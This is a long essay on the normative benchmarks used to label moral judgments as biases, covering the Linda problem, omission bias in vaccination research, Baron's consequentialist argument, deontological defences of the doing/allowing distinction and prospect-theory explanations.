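# Choosing a normative benchmark for calling a moral judgment a bias

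## What calling a moral judgment a bias presupposes

In the psychology of judgment, a bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard in a predictable direction, unlike random error, which scatters answers on both sides of the standard. Psychologists first looked for biases in judgments of probability and quantity, and later in moral judgments, such as whether harming someone is worse than letting the same harm happen, or whether a careless driver who hits a child deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who gets home safely. To score the answers, they need a normative benchmark, a standard for counting each judgment as right or wrong. They have usually chosen utilitarianism or something close to it, roughly the view that the right choice is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Many philosophers reject that view, as do many of the people being scored, so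 the strength of any finding of moral bias depends on the case for the benchmark used.

### The Linda problem

This research follows the pattern of a puzzle in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The puzzle describes a fictitious woman, Linda, as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

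That answer is wrong, and the proof takes one line. Some bank tellers are feminists and the rest are not, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist).

The last term cannot fall below zero, so the probability of "teller and feminist" cannot exceed the probability of "teller". This is the conjunction rule, and applying it requires no knowledge of Linda. It holds however likely her student politics make it that she is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it also holds in several non-standard theories of probability, so doubts about the standard theory are not grounds for rejecting the rule.

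They tried several ways to explain the result away. One possibility was that the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". But when another 119 people rated how probable each statement was, a task that gives less reason for that reading, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the plain statement was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error, and 56% did when asked which statement they would bet on. Training reduced the error more, to 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Other psychologists have replied that ordinary speakers hear "probable" as something like "plausible", in which case some of the subjects were sensibly answering a different question. This is an objection to the claim that the subjects broke the rule, not to the rule itself.

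People who grasped the rule afterwards generally accepted its authority over their own answer, and this matters as much as the proof. In interviews, most untrained subjects did not try to defend their answers. One of them conceded the rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of physicians who had made the same error about patients' symptoms seemed surprised and dismayed. Agreement was not always quick. In one group of students, 65% preferred a bad argument based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist over the valid one.

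### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive models

In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2012) distinguishes three kinds of model, and the Linda problem has an example of each. A normative model is the standard for evaluating answers, here the conjunction rule. A descriptive model is a theory of how people reach their answers. Tversky and Kahneman's theory is that people judge probability by resemblance, so they think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because she seems more like one. A prescriptive model is a design for improving people's answers, such as a statistics course.

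A good standard may be useless as advice. Baron (2025), in *Are Moral Judgments Rational?*, gives the example of division. A/B = C means that A = B × C, but a child who has to divide a large number can't do it with this definition and needs a method such as long division. Similarly, someone could hold that consequences are the standard of right action and still advise people to follow simple rules, because people often calculate consequences badly.

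Psychologists also cannot derive the normative model from what people do. If they assumed that people are rational and took the standard from people's behaviour, they would only find what they had assumed. Baron leaves the justification to philosophical and mathematical argument, though sometimes very little is needed. A question about a city's population has a right answer, and someone who gives one contestant a 0.6 chance of winning and a rival 0.7 has contradicted himself. Decisions are harder, as Baron acknowledges, because the right answer usually depends on the values of the person deciding.

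Philosophers mean more than this by "bias". Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), argues that a bias in the critical sense is a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm, one whose violation warrants a negative evaluation. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition is too broad. It seems odd to call someone biased for making the same slip in every long division, and a basketball referee who misapplies a rule equally to both teams seems incompetent rather than biased. The objection is fair about ordinary English, but psychologists have long used the word for any one-directional error. The more important difference is that Kelly requires the norm to be genuine. A psychologist can report a bias relative to utilitarianism as a neutral measurement, like reporting that one clock runs fast relative to another. Readers will mostly take this to mean that the subjects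 got morality wrong, which the measurement alone does not establish.

### Two dilemmas and four theories

The moral cases have nothing that does the work of the conjunction rule. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who argues that moral rules of thumb misfire much as intuitions about probability do, is frank about this. A moral counterpart to Linda would have to be an error that is tempting at first and beyond dispute on reflection, and he admits that such cases are hard to find. (His own remedy is a thin benchmark, on which consequences merely count for something in deciding what the law ought to be.)

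The cases psychologists use most are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

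Someone who refuses to push the man knows that five is more than one, so she makes no arithmetical mistake. She denies that the numbers settle the matter. She can also approve of flipping the switch without contradicting herself, if she sees a relevant difference between the cases. One candidate is that the man's body is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Ethical theories disagree about whether that difference matters morally.

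Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally and add it up. They approve of both sacrifices unless there are further effects to consider, such as public fear.

Deontology is a family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Deontologists appeal to rights and duties. For instance, a deontologist can permit the switch but forbid the push by appealing to a duty not to use one person merely as a means of helping others. Some deontologists think such duties are absolute, while others, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, think a weightier duty can override them.

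Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. The right act is roughly what a just, brave and compassionate person would do in the circumstances, for the reasons such a person would have. This gives no formula for solving trolley problems, but virtue ethicists tend not to see that as a flaw.

T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, now the standard one, ties wrongness to what people could justify to one another. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time and do not add up many small complaints to outweigh one grave complaint. They disagree about how they should then weigh five deaths against one.

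### Three charges in one word

*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) describes a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents the disease but has side effects that kill 5 in 10,000. Suppose three parents refuse the vaccine.

Anna refuses the vaccine because she thinks it kills 50 in 10,000. Her critic can show that this is false from the mortality figures alone, without taking any view about ethics. A critic can also identify errors of logic, such as the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, without taking a view about ethics.

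Ben knows the figures. He says that nothing matters to him here except his child's chance of survival, and he refuses anyway. His decision contradicts his own commitment. A critic needs a value to point this out, but can use the one Ben stated.

Clara knows the figures too. She holds that causing her child's death would be worse than failing to prevent it, and she accepts the higher risk to avoid being the cause. She has no false belief about the vaccine, and her statements don't contradict one another. Some of the subjects to whom Ritov and Baron gave hypothetical vaccination choices reasoned similarly, explaining that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine and less responsible, or not responsible, for a death from the disease. To call Clara biased, a critic has to add the premise that an act and an omission with the same consequences are morally equivalent. Baron adds that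 premise and defends it by arguing that people have reason to want one another to choose by expected consequences. Without some defence of this kind, a critic who calls Clara biased is saying only that she is not a consequentialist.

Psychologists use "bias" for all three parents, but the term requires an external moral benchmark only in Clara's case, because her judgment doesn't conflict with the facts, logic, or her own commitments.

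Charges like the one against Ben can establish a lot. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* describes an experiment in which McCaffery and Baron asked people about the fairness of a tax schedule. A couple earning $25,000 pays $3,000 if they have two children and $4,000 if they have none. A couple earning $100,000 pays $30,000 with two children and $33,000 without. When the researchers called the difference a surcharge on the childless, most subjects thought it too high for the poorer couple and too low for the richer one. When they called the same difference a bonus for having children, most thought it too low for the poorer couple and too high for the richer one. By these answers, the $1,000 gap at the lower income should be both smaller and larger, which is impossible under any tax schedule. As Baron remarks, none of this depends on utilitarianism.

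A contradiction between two judgments shows that at least one must be rejected, but not which one, so the tax experiment doesn't show what the right gap is. When each subject sees only one of two wordings, the contradiction is in the group's answers, and attributing it to any one person requires an inference. For this reason, Tversky and Kahneman used the word "fallacy" in the Linda problem only for people who had compared the two statements directly.

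The charge against Ben, that he contradicts himself, does not apply to Clara. Baron stresses that nonutilitarian principles can lead to results that people themselves would consider worse on the whole, and Clara may agree that more deaths are worse. But she would contradict herself only if she also believed that one must always choose the better result, which she does not.

More data about people like Clara would not settle the question. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, argue that evidence can help decide between descriptive theories but not between normative systems. In most memory experiments the problem hardly arises, since an error is simply claiming to recognise something new or failing to recognise something old. It arises often in research on reasoning, where some psychologists score answers by classical logic and others by probability theory. The problem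 is worse for moral judgment. Even Baron, who uses utilitarianism as his benchmark, grants that it seems more controversial than most of the standards psychologists apply, partly because its conclusions clash with strong intuitions. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether such a clash is a problem with utilitarianism or with the intuitions. Calling the intuition a bias assumes that the problem is with the intuition.

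### The same answers under two benchmarks

The choice of benchmark has practical consequences for an AI moral judge, meaning a language model that people use to evaluate conduct or answer moral questions. Suppose two auditors test such a model on 100 variants of the footbridge case, and it advises against pushing in 80 of them. The first auditor scores the answers by utilitarianism and records 80 errors, which she takes as strong evidence of a bias against harmful action. The second scores the same transcripts by a strict rule against using people as means and records 20 errors, all in the opposite direction. If the developer retrains the model until the first auditor is satisfied, the second will report that it has gone from mildly flawed to thoroughly bad.

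Both auditors can object if the model misreports mortality figures, or if it calls the same tax gap too large under one description and too small under another. But they disagree about an advisory system that reasons as Clara does, and nobody can audit that reasoning until someone has chosen a standard.

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several benchmarks. One is the expected consequences of a choice for everyone's goals or well-being. Deontologists would judge by duties and rights. Other proposals evaluate a moral rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, or score judgments only in cases where all the main ethical theories agree. A benchmark could also weight each theory by its credence, the degree of belief it deserves, or use the answers people give after more reflection.

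## Scoring moral judgments by their expected consequences

Jonathan Baron thinks Clara is making a mistake when she refuses the vaccine. His argument in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* starts from what people are doing when they tell one another how to behave, rather than from the claim that utilitarianism is true.

### Which norms people have reason to urge on one another

Baron defends a modest form of consequentialism there. The best decision is the one that can be expected to lead to the best state of affairs, all things considered, for people's goals. Goals are the criteria people use to rank states of affairs, and they range from quenching a thirst to financial security to the good of society. Baron gives no formula for adding up one person's gains and another's losses, and he leaves open how much weight people should give their own goals. Only expected results count, so a decision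 can be right even if it turns out badly.

People often endorse norms, for example by calling a neighbour selfish or telling a child to share. The basic function of such remarks is to get others to conform. Baron treats normative standards as abstractions from this practice, so to find the right standard, one should ask which norms people have reason to urge on each other.

People's existing moral convictions cannot count as reasons for endorsing a norm. Someone who thinks active euthanasia should be illegal wants others to agree, but if that conviction could support a norm against euthanasia, the opposite conviction could equally support the opposite norm. Baron therefore asks everyone to set aside, during the inquiry, the norms they already hold and any goals derived from them.

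This leaves people's other goals, some selfish and some altruistic. People want others to help them and not hurt them, but they also care about others and want them to get what they want. Baron holds that there is nothing else to appeal to, because goals are by definition people's motives for doing anything. People therefore have reason to endorse a norm only to the extent that it helps them collectively achieve their goals.

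Suppose the choice is between a narrow norm against harmful acts and a broad norm against both harmful acts and harmful omissions. The broad norm requires people to help whenever not helping would do more harm than helping, counting the helper's effort and regret as harms. Someone who persuades others to adopt only the narrow norm loses all the help that would have benefited him more than it harmed them, so he has reason to urge the broad one. He might want to exempt himself, but then he would lose credibility with the people he is trying to persuade.

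Baron allows some distinctions between acts and omissions. If most patients in some condition would want doctors to withdraw life support but would not want a lethal injection, a doctor who doesn't know a particular patient's wishes has reason to treat the two differently. That reason depends on what patients want, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who knows that her patient is indifferent between the two.

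The argument is strongest for vaccination. A girl who faces the same risks as Clara's child, 10 in 10,000 from the disease and 5 in 10,000 from the vaccine, wants to live. She therefore has reason to want whoever decides for her to follow a norm that favours vaccination, as does anyone who might be in her position. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument, following the philosopher R. M. Hare. If the person deciding leaves her unvaccinated because he is horrified by the thought of putting others at risk through his own act, she bears twice the risk. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) call justifying inaction by the regret one would feel after acting a kind of selfishness, since the people who die are not the ones who feel the regret.

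One could object that a vaccination programme uses the children who die of side effects as a means of protecting the others. In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* Baron replies that it seems inconsistent to call a choice rational for each individual but immoral when applied to the population. The reply works if every child starts with the same risks, because then vaccination improves every child's prospects. It doesn't apply to the man on the footbridge, who has nothing to gain from a push that kills him. To use a Golden Rule argument on him, we would have to ask him to forget which of the six people he is. Someone could therefore accept everything Baron says about the girl and still never push the man.

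### How people choose between causing and allowing harm

Ritov and Baron first described to 53 undergraduates a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. They asked for the highest death rate from a vaccine's side effects at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept up to 9 in 10,000, but just 9% of the students went that high. Fifty-seven percent gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths at all. (Ritov and Baron remark elsewhere in the paper that most of their subjects show no bias, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

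Some of those students may have disliked compulsion, but a second experiment, with about two dozen usable answers, also asked about a decision for one's own child. The highest vaccine risk that subjects would accept averaged about 5.5 in 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 for a compulsory programme. Baron's 1994 summary of this work gave an average of about 5 in 10,000 among the reluctant subjects, half the risk of the disease. One subject in a pilot study gave the familiar reason, greater responsibility for a death from the vaccine, while acknowledging that it "sounds strange."

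Ritov and Baron also varied the story, which helps show what people minded. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, the share of students accepting the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. In another variation, the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to prevent the disease, and the average limit for one's own child rose from 5.5 to 7.1. So people were partly reluctant to cause a death that would not otherwise have happened. But someone minimising deaths would have answered 9 in both versions, and the average was still about 1.9 short of that when the vaccine killed no one, compared with about 3.5 in the ordinary version. Roughly half of the shortfall must have some other source, perhaps distrust of the vaccine or confusion about the task. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenge the standard reading of such studies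 more broadly, questioning both the "omission" and the "bias".

Subjects in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) judged the conduct of John, a club tennis player who is having dinner with the champion Ivan Lendl before their match. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing. Of 36 subjects, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 thought the recommendation was more immoral than the silence, and none thought the silence was worse.

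In an earlier version of the story, which did not say that John had been about to speak, 37 of 57 subjects (65%) rated the omissions less bad than the acts. The drop from 65% to 30% suggests that some of the difference people see between acts and omissions comes from guesses about how determined the person was, although the researchers had changed other details too. In a medical case, 48 subjects compared leaving an infection untreated (a 20% chance of brain damage) with treating it (a 15% chance). Only 13% of their ratings favoured doing nothing. When the researchers swapped the risks, 2% favoured the more dangerous treatment. This suggests that a preference for the more harmful omission exists but was rare in this case.

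The basic effect on moral judgment has held up. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found that people rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through omission, even when different people read each version. Some evidence also comes from real parents. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found that the bias was associated with resistance to vaccination. This is only a correlation, and the readers were unusually interested in the question. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021) attributes parents' reluctance partly to their view that taking action makes them more morally culpable.

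Spranca and colleagues put the two endings of John's story next to each other, so their subjects knew what they were comparing. Unlike most people who got the Linda problem wrong, those who judge John's act more harshly than his omission can cite a rule that fits their answer. Baron accepts that researchers therefore cannot say these subjects are violating rules they endorse, and need a normative theory to find fault with them. Spranca and colleagues accordingly define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones, and add that someone can have a bias and still deny it after reflection. They assume, based on philosophical arguments, that the difference between acts and omissions does not matter morally, and they do not test this assumption.

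However, when Baron (1992), in *The effect of normative beliefs on anticipated emotions*, presented subjects with a Golden Rule argument, the bias against vaccination largely disappeared. This is the best evidence that many reluctant subjects had just not looked at the choice from the child's side and were not acting on a considered principle. Still, an unsound argument can persuade people, and a harder test would set the Golden Rule argument against the best argument for the other side. The change of mind may also not extend to other cases. Here the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, so a subject could give up her reluctance to vaccinate and still think it wrong to kill one stranger to save two others.

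### Good rules carried too far

Baron argues that when people follow a rule that leads to more deaths, they are applying a good rule too broadly. Harmful acts are usually worse than harmful omissions because they are more often intentional and the person acting more often knows what will happen. A rule that treats acts more severely therefore gives the right answer most of the time. But people learn the rule without learning why it works, so they also apply it where intention and knowledge are the same, as in the story about John.

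Baron compares the overgeneralization of moral rules to a mistake that the psychologist Max Wertheimer observed in geometry pupils. Pupils who had learned that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height applied the formula to other figures that looked roughly similar. A pupil who remembers that the formula works by turning the parallelogram into a rectangle can see that it won't work for a trapezoid. Moral rules are harder to correct because people grow attached to them, as they don't to a formula for area. A parent who sees a boy twisting his brother's arm says "don't hurt people" to deal quickly with that case, without working out a theory of harm. The boy grows attached to the rule, and decades later he may vote against a policy because it hurts a few people, even though it helps many more.

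He offers the same explanation for judgments about punishment. In one study, Baron and Ritov asked subjects to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had harmed people, with no clear negligence by the company. In one version, a higher penalty would push companies to make safer products, while in the other it would drive the product off the market and leave only less safe ones. Most subjects, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. Penalties usually deter, and the subjects seem to have imposed them out of habit, without asking whether they would deter anything in this case.

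Baron acknowledges that direct evidence about how such rules develop is still needed. *The omission strategy* offers a rival explanation, attributing people's choices between acting and not acting to how people morally judge others for acts and omissions. Suppose a parent declines the vaccine because other people would blame her more for a death she had caused than for one she had failed to prevent. She may be pursuing one of her own goals, avoiding blame, quite efficiently. On Spranca and colleagues' definition, the bias would then lie largely with the people whose blame she fears, because that fear leads her to leave the child at greater risk.

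The geometry comparison also has a gap. A teacher can measure the trapezoid to show the pupil that the formula gives the wrong area, but to show that people have carried a moral rule too far, Baron has to know what the rule is for, and he takes this from his argument about goals. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die *in itself* will say that the rule applies to John and to the vaccine for the same reason it applies anywhere else. So the diagnosis can explain departures from the benchmark to someone who already accepts it, but it gives no independent reason to accept the benchmark.

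Other objections trouble Baron less. A defender of common rules might say that cultural and biological evolution have brought them close to the best that people can manage. Baron replies that a rule can spread without being worth endorsing. Chauvinism, for example, could spread because chauvinist nations conquer their neighbours, but this would give nobody a reason to be a chauvinist. He also argues that the biases are not built into human thinking as optical illusions are, since many subjects do not show them.

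He takes more seriously the worry that refining a rule takes effort and may go wrong, as when a married person reasons his way to the conclusion that this particular affair is for the best. But he thinks this worry affects what to teach people, not the standard for judging the results. He says the effort of learning a better rule may be a good reason not to learn it, but it does not justify high confidence in the cruder one. Spranca and colleagues similarly allow that people might make better judgments on the whole by consistently treating acts as worse than omissions than by trying to reason ideally, a possibility they take from Hare. They consider this unlikely but do not claim that their experiments rule it out.

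### Setting prior norms aside

Most deontologists will object to an earlier step in the argument, the instruction to set existing norms aside. They believe in constraints, which are limits on what one may do to people even for the sake of better results. Clara thinks she has a reason not to give her child the vaccine, because it might make her the cause of the child's death. Baron excludes that reason because it derives from a norm she already holds, but he allows her wish for the child to live because it is a goal. He then finds that only goals are left because he has already excluded the reasons that come from norms.

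Baron can reply that the exclusion is even-handed, since convinced utilitarians have to set their norms aside too. Clara can keep her constraint, but she has to give some reason for it other than the constraint itself. Baron makes the same demand of philosophers who defend the distinction between acts and omissions by appealing to their intuitions about cases. Those intuitions are what is in dispute, and philosophers grew up with the same rules as everyone else. He doesn't think it helps to work the intuitions into a coherent system, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, because the disputed distinction could end up at the centre of that system. Ritov and Baron add that any principle in favour of the more harmful omission needs a strong justification, because following it leads to more deaths.

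Baron reasonably asks for a justification that doesn't repeat the conclusion, but he also restricts the form it can take. He asks how far a norm would help people achieve their goals, which is already a question about consequences, though of norms rather than acts. Contractualists also set prior norms aside, but they weigh objections person by person, so they can arrive at limits on what people may do to one person to benefit others. So starting without moral assumptions does not by itself lead to Baron's standard. He also needs the premise that only goals give people reasons to endorse norms, and Clara can reject that premise without contradicting herself.

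Motives are also hard to sort into goals and norms. Baron does count an aversion to harmful action when it is nonmoral, as with patients who would not want a lethal injection. Clara's aversion would therefore count if she thinks causing death is wrong because she dislikes it, but not if she dislikes it because she thinks it is wrong, and she may not know which is true. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), Baron separates altruistic goals from "moralistic" ones, which people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests. Clara's refusal fits that description well, since her child bears the extra risk. The description does not fit a man who refuses a vaccine for himself on the same grounds, at least if the disease is not contagious.

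### Bias or cost

By 2025 Baron was also making a more cautious claim. In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* he argues that even people who reject utilitarianism can use it as a yardstick, though he does not defend the theory directly. He reasons that if people consistently prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts, we should not be surprised when the results are worse than they could have been. By a worse result he means one that people would judge worse if they ignored how it came about. Measuring departures from utilitarianism at least shows what may be lost by following other rules.

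In one of his examples, two groups of 100 patients need liver transplants, and there are only 100 livers. A transplant gives patients in group A a 70% chance of survival and patients in group B a 30% chance. If all the livers go to group A, about 70 people survive. If each group gets half, about 50 do (35 in group A and 15 in group B). Only a minority of subjects in studies of this kind gave everything to group A, and many wanted an equal split. By the utilitarian yardstick, the equal split is worse by 20 lives. People who favour it as the fair solution ought to want to know this, and many have probably never done the calculation.

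Knowing the cost doesn't show that the equal split is a mistake, however, because someone could accept that cost to give the patients in group B a chance. Baron and his colleague James Jurney found people who reasoned this way about a large tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. Thirty-nine percent of their subjects would vote for the tax. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought that it would do more good than harm. Among these opponents, 85% objected that the tax was unfair and 75% that it would harm some people. They already agreed with Baron about the consequences, so they would learn nothing new from having their votes scored that way. To call their votes biased in any sense that implies a mistake, he needs his 1994 argument or another that supports the same conclusion. His later, more cautious claim supports saying only that the votes have a cost.

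Calling a judgment biased is easier to defend when people abandon the rule behind it after hearing an argument about how the rule affects people, as many of the vaccination subjects did. The results for punishment were more mixed. Baron reports that a large fraction of the students in one study said they had never heard that deterrence, as opposed to retribution, could justify punishment. Some accepted the argument when they heard it, and others rejected it. Calling the judgments of those who rejected it biased adds little to saying that they disagree with Baron about what punishment is for.

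A measurement of how much worse a judgment makes the outcome can be wrong if researchers and subjects disagree about which outcome is worse. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, criticise another research group's experiments on moral dilemmas partly because subjects may not accept the researchers' assumptions about this. Baron and Goodwin asked their own subjects to judge the consequences as well as the norms. The gasoline study includes the same safeguard, but the vaccination studies do not.

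Baron has also come to think that "omission bias", a name he and Ritov coined, is misleading. In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* he says that a plain preference for doing nothing plays only a minor part. He now gives two main causes: commitment to rules against particular acts, and a narrow idea of causation, which holds people responsible for a harm if a chain of events leads to it from something they did, whether or not they could have prevented it. He and Edward Royzman tested this with a scenario in which a missile is heading for a large airliner. Subjects strongly preferred doing nothing to moving a small plane into the missile's path, but only weakly preferred doing nothing to turning the airliner away, which would let the missile hit a small plane behind it. A simple preference for inaction would not explain why they distinguished between these ways of causing a death.

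Baron recommends that people in public debate direct the charge of bias only at particular arguments, never at positions or people. For example, one argument against free-trade agreements is that it is wrong to hurt some workers in order to help others. He thinks the laboratory evidence gives reason to suspect that argument. The evidence gives no reason to think that the other arguments against free trade are bad, or that its opponents are more prone to error than its supporters.

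## The case that departures from consequentialism are principles, not errors

Clara refuses the vaccine because it might make her the cause of her child's death. Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm all argue that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, so they would deny that people make a mistake just by drawing this distinction in an experiment. But their arguments don't support everything that subjects do in the experiments, and they may not support Clara's refusal.

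### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot compared two rescues. In one, five people are drowning in one place and one person in another, and the rescuers can reach only one place in time. In the other, five people are drowning, and the rescuers can reach them in time only by driving over a man who is trapped on the road and could otherwise be freed later. Foot thinks the rescuers may leave the one person to drown but may not drive over the man, although in both rescues five people live and one dies. In her view, everyone in danger has a claim to help, and five such claims can outweigh one, but the man on the road has a stricter claim not to be killed.

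This distinction differs slightly from the one between acts and omissions that psychologists test. Foot counts switching off a respirator as allowing a death, although the doctor acts, because the illness then runs its course. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives an example in which inaction counts as doing harm. A train on automatic control is on its way to save five people when a passenger at the controls sees a man trapped on the track. If she does nothing, the train will kill him. Quinn classes this as doing harm because she wants the train to cross that stretch of track, and its crossing kills the man. If she were instead at the back of the train treating five injured passengers, and could save the man only by leaving them, she would merely be allowing his death, because the train's motion would be no use to her.

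Quinn bases the distinction on rights. A person's body and mind are parts of him, so he ought to have the main say over what others do to them. If others were allowed to kill him whenever that would save more lives, he would not really have that say. Kamm argues from what the victim loses. Someone we kill loses a life he would have had without us, whereas someone we let die loses only what he could have had with our help. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* describes a further asymmetry in two cases about a driver, Maria, who will die unless she reaches a hospital. It seems permissible for a bystander to stop her from running over a man on a bridge, but not to force her to give up her own life to help him.

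Fiona Woollard, quoted in Colombo's *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (2018), argues that if doing and allowing harm were equivalent, either we may kill to protect our personal projects, or we must make constant sacrifices to save other people's lives. Many utilitarians accept that we must make these sacrifices, so the argument mainly persuades people who already find that demand excessive.

The philosophers on the other side also have arguments that don't depend on an experimenter's say-so. Spranca and colleagues cite Jonathan Bennett, who suggested that acts and omissions differ in how many of a person's possible movements would lead to the result. John has few ways of recommending the salad dressing to Lendl, but many ways of not stopping him from eating it. It is hard to see why this difference should matter morally. A defender of Quinn can agree, and reply that Bennett has analysed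 the wrong distinction.

James Rachels compared two cases that differ only in whether a man kills or lets die. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* accepts his verdict on Smith and Jones but reports Shelly Kagan's objection that Rachels assumes a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases, as if the wrongness of an act were a sum. Perhaps the distinction limits what people may do for good ends but makes no difference when their ends are murderous. The objection also applies to Foot's two rescues, which can't show that doing harm is worse in every case.

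An experimenter who scores every difference between acts and omissions as a mistake has therefore assumed that Foot, Quinn and Kamm are wrong. But a nonconsequentialist would not score every difference as correct. John keeps quiet because he wants Lendl to eat the dressing, so by something like Quinn's test his silence may count as doing harm. This is open to argument, because Quinn was writing about the movements of objects and Lendl orders for himself. If the silence does count as doing harm, a follower of Quinn could agree with the experimenters that the ten subjects who thought the recommendation was worse were mistaken.

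Clara may be in no better position, because the right Quinn describes protects a person's say over his own body, and her child is too young to exercise it. Quinn therefore gives her no obvious answer to Baron's Golden Rule argument for vaccinating the child.

### Losses and gains

Foot and Quinn both rely on people's reactions to cases like the two rescues. Tamara Horowitz argued in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) that prospect theory can explain such reactions without any moral distinction. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. The wording of a choice can shift the reference point. To avoid a loss, people also take risks that they would not take to increase a gain.

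Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example is a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. A second group chose between the same options, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble. People see the outcomes as gains when they are described as lives saved and as losses when they are described as deaths.

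Horowitz's explanation carries over to the rescues. The six people in the water are as good as dead, so saving any of them is a gain, and five is a bigger gain than one. The man on the road is going to live, so his death is a loss, and it can outweigh the gain of saving five. If a gain of *n* lives is worth v(*n*) and a loss of *n* lives is worth −λv(*n*), with λ greater than 1, people will refuse to drive on when

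λv(1) > v(5).

Ordinary loss aversion is too weak to explain the usual answer, that one should not drive over the man to save the five. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money that λ is about 2.25 and v(*x*) is about *x* to the power 0.88. With these values, the man's death is worth −2.25 and saving the five is worth about 4.1, so loss aversion predicts that people would choose to drive over him. People may value lives quite differently from money, but if v kept the same shape, λ would have to be above about 4.1 to give the usual answer. Similarly, Baron and Ritov (1994) point out in *Reference points and omission bias* that loss aversion cannot explain why some people would accept no vaccine risk at all, unless gains count for nothing.

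Kamm (1998) responded to the challenge the same year in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*. As Colombo reconstructs her position, losses and gains describe how people end up, while doing and allowing describe how an agent brings that about. In the disease problem, the disease causes every death, whichever programme the official chooses. The first wording makes the deaths look like gains he fails to provide, and the second makes them look like losses he fails to prevent. Under both wordings he only allows deaths, whereas the driver imposes a loss on the man on the road. Since people's preferences change even though the official allows deaths in both cases, the change is not evidence about the difference between doing and allowing.

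To tell the two explanations apart, we have to keep the loss the same and change only how it comes about. Suppose a healthy man is asleep on the road to the five drowning people. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards him, and if the rescuers stop to drag him clear, the five will drown. In the other, there is no boulder, but the rescuers can get through only by driving over him. If the reference point is his present condition, his death is a loss in both versions. Horowitz should then predict the same verdict on both, while Kamm would expect people to permit driving past him and forbid driving over him.

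Horowitz could reply that the man in the path of the boulder is already as good as dead, so his death is only a missed gain. But then she would be measuring losses against what would happen if the rescuers stayed away. A "loss" would then be roughly a harm that the agent adds to the world, which is close to what Foot meant by doing harm. Unless Horowitz can fix the reference point some other way, her explanation will rename the distinction without explaining it away. Colombo makes a related complaint. To reduce doing and allowing to losses and gains, one would need cases that are otherwise alike, and the moral difference between them would have to disappear once the losses are equal. Nobody has found it easy to construct such cases.

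Baron and Ritov varied the status quo separately from whether a person acts. In one of their studies, 89 subjects rated decisions about cholesterol drugs. The current level was either 50% or 20% above normal, and the two options would bring it to 30% or 40% above normal, so both were gains in the first case and losses in the second. Subjects tended to rate doing nothing above switching drugs when the result was the same, and this tendency was no stronger for losses than for gains. This counts against explanations that measure losses from the status quo, but not against loss aversion measured from the result of doing nothing, which Baron and Ritov think explains a good deal of their data. The findings about cholesterol drugs also may not apply to cases like running someone over.

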